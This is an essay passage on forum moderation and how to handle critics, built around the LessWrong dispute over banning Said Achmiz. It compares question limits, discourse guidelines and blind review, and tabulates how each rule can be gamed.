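In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) describes how he thinks threads with Achmiz typically went. Achmiz would ask a question that made the author look negligent if it went unanswered. The author would write a long reply, and Achmiz would call it insufficient. If somebody asked what standard the author had failed to meet, Achmiz would deny that he was judging. Habryka guesses that an acceptable answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. A critic can also drop out at any point without losing face, but readers may take an author's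 silence as an admission.

Habryka believes voting makes this worse. A critical question usually gets upvotes at first, but few readers follow a thread to its third or fourth reply. By then, he thinks, most of the votes come from moderators and a handful of users with a strong interest in Achmiz, and the author mistakes their votes for the opinion of the whole site. This is also a guess. Habryka says he isn't confident about it and did not look at the voting data, which LessWrong keeps private even from its administrators except when they investigate abuse.

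The moderators had tried milder measures. They warned Achmiz, let authors ban individual users from their own posts, and in 2023 limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka draws some general rules from the case. Commenters are partly responsible for a meaning that many readers consistently find in their comments, even if they deny it, and nobody should try to win an argument by outlasting the other side. Achmiz's status earned him leniency as well as attention. Habryka says the moderators tolerated him for longer because of his work on the websites, and he stands by that.

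Achmiz rejected this account. He said he simply disagreed with the moderators about what a forum's norms should be, and that Habryka was assuming the moderators were right when he talked about getting Achmiz to "understand".

### The defence of the critic

Nine months later, Zack M. Davis (2026) replied with the 18,000-word *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written over 100 LessWrong posts, recalls asking for help with a passage that readers had misunderstood. Achmiz rejected one explanation after another until Davis cut an analogy he was very fond of, which made the passage clear. Davis thinks most people would have noticed his fondness for the analogy and let him keep it.

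Davis argues that a forum can force people to improve their arguments only if commenters point out whatever is wrong. Habryka reports that authors complained that comments felt dismissive or concerned minor points, and Davis notices that they didn't complain that the comments were false. Davis accepts that asking a question is easier than answering it, but sees no problem in that, because an honest author gains by learning of a flaw and readers can ignore or downvote a foolish question. If an author mentions having heard of some awful cases and Achmiz asks for examples, Achmiz may suspect that there are none. Davis thinks asking is still better than accusing the author of having none, because the author might have some.

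Authors could already ban Achmiz from their own posts, and eight had done so. Davis concludes that the site-wide ban served to protect the reputations of insiders. He expects a forum that does this to attract people who don't care whether what they say is true.

Davis also checked some of Habryka's claims. Habryka had named the bloggers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich among the authors Achmiz discouraged. Alexander told Davis he couldn't remember any personal experience with Achmiz. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz became a good one when he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. A third author, who writes as Benquo, denies in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* that a quarrel with Achmiz was a major reason for leaving the site. Habryka answered that Alexander had probably forgotten a conversation from around 2019, and that authors'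 complaints had not decided the matter. Davis lists several authors who did complain, including Sabien, who withheld a post because of Achmiz. Achmiz clearly put off some good writers, but the record doesn't show that there were many.

### What an unanswered question shows

One of the disputed comments shows why both sides felt wronged. In 2018 Achmiz quoted two passages from a post about teaching side by side and added only "Hm." Davis explains the objection this way: the author had complained that schooling was distant from ordinary life, then held up the skills in time-travel stories as a model. That is a fair objection, and the author could have answered it. But Achmiz left out the one sentence that would have stated it, so the author first had to work out what it was, and a reader who admired Achmiz could have supplied a better one, much as Sperber's listeners do for their gurus.

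Davis is also right that silence can be evidence, since an author who can't answer is more likely to say nothing than one who can. But the evidence weakens as the number of questions grows. Suppose an author who receives only one question leaves it unanswered 80% of the time if the post is empty and 20% of the time if it is sound (the figures are invented). Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an empty post. If the critic asks thirty questions, even a good author will run out of time, and the chance that any one question goes unanswered might be 95% for an empty post and 75% for a sound one. The ratio falls to about 1.3. The thirty silences also shouldn't be counted as independent pieces of evidence, because one busy week could explain them all.

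A critic who wants to expose an empty post therefore does better with one well-chosen question. This supports limiting the number of questions, as LessWrong did in 2023, more than a ban. Habryka would answer that the limit had been tried, and that Achmiz behaved better for a few months and then went back to calling for authors to face censure when they used their moderation tools. Davis read the same comments and found them reasonable. Nobody seems to have compared the posts and criticism on LessWrong before and after the ban, so its effect on either is unknown.

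### Written guidelines

Some communities write down how members should argue. Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a set of guidelines for LessWrong, asks people to make clear how confident they are and to separate what they observed from what they inferred. To follow them, the seminar listener who said a monitoring plan wouldn't survive contact with real intelligence would have to say something like: "I have seen two monitors get worse after developers trained models against them. I infer that yours will too, and I'm about 70% sure."

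This removes the credit people get for sounding certain, gives the designer an observation to check, and produces a number that somebody can score later. It disadvantages critics who can recognise a problem but can't yet explain how. The nurses who recognised infections in newborns, for example, could not at first have named the signs they had observed.

Whoever writes a forum's guidelines gains influence. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, was uneasy that Sabien had called his own preferences "basics" while blocking Davis from commenting on his posts. Arnold had the same worry about *Killing Socrates*, which he took to be aimed at Achmiz, who couldn't reply there. He suggested that everyone should be able to comment on any post that tries to change a site's norms. No study seems to show whether such guidelines make objections on these forums more accurate.

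### Hiding the author's name

In blind review, the people judging a text don't know who wrote it. *Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant* (2025), an earlier post by Davis, gives a reason to favour this. Davis once made a mathematical claim that failed because some continuous functions are unbounded, and a commenter corrected him. The correction would have been just as useful from a stranger, or from a program that printed random letters and happened to produce it.

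Habryka replied that most criticism is instead easy to write, often wrong and hard to evaluate, so readers sensibly want to know whether the critic has done good work before. Davis had already partly agreed, accepting that the author's record matters when readers are unsure what a comment is worth. The two positions are fairly compatible, because hiding the critic's name removes little useful information when anyone can check the objection, but may remove most of the evidence for a hunch.

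A grant panel can get the benefits of both anonymous and named review by reading each objection twice. Reviewers first score it without knowing who wrote it. They then learn the name and may change the score if they write down why. The organiser can see how much the names raised or lowered the scores.

The evidence for blind review is better than for the other rules, though it doesn't come from studies of objections to alignment plans. At a computer science conference in 2017, reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors than reviewers who could not. Hoogeveen and colleagues' study of the Einstein effect also found that names matter. In a field as small as AI safety, reviewers will often recognise an author by a favourite argument even when names are hidden.

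### How each rule can go wrong

| Rule | How people can game it | True objections it may silence |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that grow with karma | Post often, and say what established members like | Those that established members find wrong or annoying |
| Separate agreement vote | Use the approval vote to punish disagreement anyway | Unpopular ones, if readers click "disagree" and never reply |
| Authors ban users from their posts | Ban whoever is likely to find the flaw | Those from the critics who know the plan best |
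| Site-wide ban | Complain about a critic until the moderators tire of the dispute | Everything the critic would have said, including what nobody else would ask |
| Limit on questions | Share the questions out among friends | The third or fourth, if the earlier answers were evasive |
| Guidelines on confidence and evidence | Attach a precise number to a guess, or demand one from opponents only | Sound intuitions that the critic can't yet break down |
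| Blind review | Hint at one's identity, or write in a recognisable style | Hunches that deserve weight because of the critic's record |

Such rules are easier to test in a seminar than on a forum, because the organiser can switch them on and off. The organiser might toss a coin before each meeting. On heads, each critic may ask the speaker two questions and must say what they will conclude if there is no good answer. On tails, there is no limit. After twenty or thirty meetings, someone who doesn't know which rule applied can read the notes and count the objections that identified a failing step, and how many of those the speaker later confirmed. The organiser should also ask speakers after each meeting whether they would bring another plan, because the counts will miss speakers who don't return.
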